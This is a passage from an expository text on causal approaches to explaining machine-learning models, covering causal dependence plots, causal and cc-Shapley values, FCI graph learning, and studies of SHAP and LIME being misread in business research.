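The total effect of a feature includes everything that follows from changing it. Its direct effect is the part that remains when the other features stay fixed. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, show how different they can be. In their simulation, parental income $P$ affects school funding $F$, and both affect a graduate's starting salary $S$. Apart from random noise,

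$$F = 2P^3 , \qquad S = F - P^2 .$$

If $P$ rises from 0.5 to 1 and funding stays fixed, the salary falls by 0.75. If funding changes with $P$, funding rises by 1.75, so the salary rises by 1.

A causal dependence plot can show a feature's total or direct effect on a network's prediction. To plot the total effect, the analyst sets the feature to a new value, uses a causal model to work out how the other features would respond, and runs the network on the resulting values. To plot the direct effect, the analyst changes the feature but keeps the others at their recorded values. Loftus and colleagues prove that the direct-effect plot is the same as a partial dependence plot. This is consistent with Zhao and Hastie's result, because a feature's direct and total effects on the prediction are equal when it affects none of the other features.

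Using the right causal graph doesn't correct errors in the trained model. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on the salary data, and the plot accurately showed that its prediction rose with parental income at fixed funding, although the true direct effect is negative. The forest probably made this error because funding follows income closely in the data, which left few training cases with high income and low funding.

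Zhao and Hastie found a similar reversal in the Boston data. House prices generally rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but when the other features are fixed, the random forest's predictions fall with distance, mainly close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people will pay more to live near work if all else is equal, but that areas near the centres have drawbacks such as more crime.

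The sales calls in the subscriber study also have direct and indirect effects. According to the published equations, one more call adds about 0.27 to the log-odds of renewal. Only 0.035 of this is direct. The rest arises mainly because calls lead to further interactions with the customer and increase the customer's need for the product. A model that includes the interactions attributes part of the calls' effect to them. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true total effect. This worked because nothing else in the simulation influences the number of calls. If staff called the most interested customers more often, a model with only sales calls would overstate their effect.

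### Attributions that use a causal graph

Shapley values can also take a causal graph into account. In 2020 Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values, which use the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S) \right] .$$

The formula looks like the one that justifies marginal replacement, but here the intervention changes the person's actual circumstances instead of the fields on a form. Other features may therefore change before the network receives them.

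Take the lender whose score depends only on postcode, and the southern applicant on £20,000 whose score is 0.15 below average. The causal Shapley values depend on why income and postcode are correlated:

| Assumed cause of the correlation | Postcode | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode affects income, or a confounder affects both | −0.15 | 0 |
| Income affects postcode | −0.105 | −0.045 |

The first row matches the marginal values for this applicant, and the second matches the conditional ones. Both rows have the same network and data, so we can't use the network or the data to tell which row is right.

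A causal graph of the features doesn't remove the problem of suppressors. Martin and Haufe, critics with a method of their own, report that causal Shapley values still give carbohydrate a negative value in the breakfast example. This happens because the model's estimate falls as carbohydrate rises when the glucose reading is fixed, and the Shapley value includes that fall.

Their alternative, cc-Shapley, treats the feature under study differently from the features that form its context. It replaces a feature's usual contribution with

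$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)] .$$

The analyst observes feature $j$ but sets the context features $S$ by intervention. If someone sets the glucose reading to 130, the reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so the size of the breakfast gives no information about diabetes and carbohydrate gets a value of zero. In a second simulation, a high body mass index appeared to go with a lower risk of diabetes under ordinary Shapley values. Using cc-Shapley values reversed the sign, in agreement with medical knowledge.

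The formula uses the outcome $Y$ instead of the network's output, so cc-Shapley values describe the data rather than a particular network. They aren't real-world effects either, because the glucose reading gets a positive value even though changing the reading doesn't give anyone diabetes. Martin and Haufe also consider do-Shapley values, a method from 2022 that intervenes on every feature, but object that these values are zero for every feature in cases like this one. Zero would be the right answer for someone asking which feature to change to prevent diabetes.

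All of these methods need a causal graph that someone knows or can learn from data. Martin and Haufe used an existing algorithm to learn graphs for 3,000 simulated linear systems. When one feature acted mostly as a collider, including it by intervention left another feature's coefficient almost unchanged, whereas including it in an ordinary regression often changed that coefficient a great deal. But these systems suited the algorithm, because they were linear, their noise wasn't normally distributed, and they had no hidden confounders. Real data may not meet any of these conditions. Loftus and colleagues argue that nobody can give a causal explanation without causal assumptions, and suggest plotting the results for several plausible graphs. In the salary example, they show the range between a graph where parental income affects school funding and one where it doesn't.

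### Learning a graph with hidden confounders

For an image network, even input effects can be hard to measure. Changing the shape of a bird's wing in a photograph requires editing many pixels, and a realistic edit may alter other features as well. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) instead learn a causal graph that links features a person can recognise to the network's output.

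They use an algorithm called FCI, which tests which features remain related to each other, or to the output, when others are held constant. FCI allows for unmeasured confounders. A plain arrow in the resulting graph means the feature causes the output. A double-headed arrow means the feature and the output only share an unmeasured cause. When the data fit either explanation, the arrow has a small circle at its tail.

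To test this, they generated 5,000 images of bars, circles and rectangles. The label depended only on vertical bars and circles, but rectangles were more common in images with circles. They trained a network to 81% accuracy, then left circles out of the list of features. FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output, and it linked rectangles to the output only through an unmeasured cause.

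They also trained a network to sort 3,538 photographs of birds into nine groups, and repeated the analysis on 50 random resamples of the data. Wing shape and wing pattern were the most consistent causes of its output. This is plausible, but Sani and colleagues point out that they have no ground truth to check it against. Someone could test it by generating realistic images that differ only in the wing.

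The method works from a file of predictions, so it suits an outsider who can't query the network. But if confounding is possible everywhere, the graph may contain few definite arrows. The graph also shows what causes the network's prediction, not what causes the real outcome. For the pneumonia model, it could correctly show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but that wouldn't justify sending a patient with asthma home.

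### Attributions in business research

Researchers often treat attributions as evidence about the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42% clearly drew conclusions about the data from the explanations, and that another 15% used ambiguous language. One paper claimed to have found what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

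They then tested whether such conclusions are right. In simulated data on 5,000 loan applicants, approval depended on a weighted sum of ten features, such as credit score and income. They trained a neural network that was 86% accurate and compared SHAP and LIME explanations of its predictions for 100 applicants with the true effects. SHAP was no better than random numbers at recovering the signs of the effects or the order of the features, and LIME was better but still not good.

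A larger test used 100 generated datasets with 3 to 100 features. The conditions were close to ideal, since the features were independent, the labels had no noise and the models were 82% to 99% accurate. With more than 20 features, SHAP's signs were generally right less than half the time, and LIME's about half the time.

Much of SHAP's poor result came from reading a SHAP value as a slope. The SHAP values of a linear function change sign at each feature's average, so for symmetrically spread features they would match the sign of the slope only half the time, even if the network and the SHAP values were perfect. To correct for this, Ragodos and colleagues divided each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average. In the loan data, this raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6.

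The remaining errors had other causes. The corrected SHAP values improved when the network was more accurate and when the researchers made the features independent, but they still contained errors when the network separated approvals from rejections almost perfectly. Ragodos and colleagues use "marginal effects" to mean relationships in the data, which are causal only under further assumptions. Their loan data contained every feature that affected approval, whereas a company's real records may lack an important one, such as the customer's need for the product.
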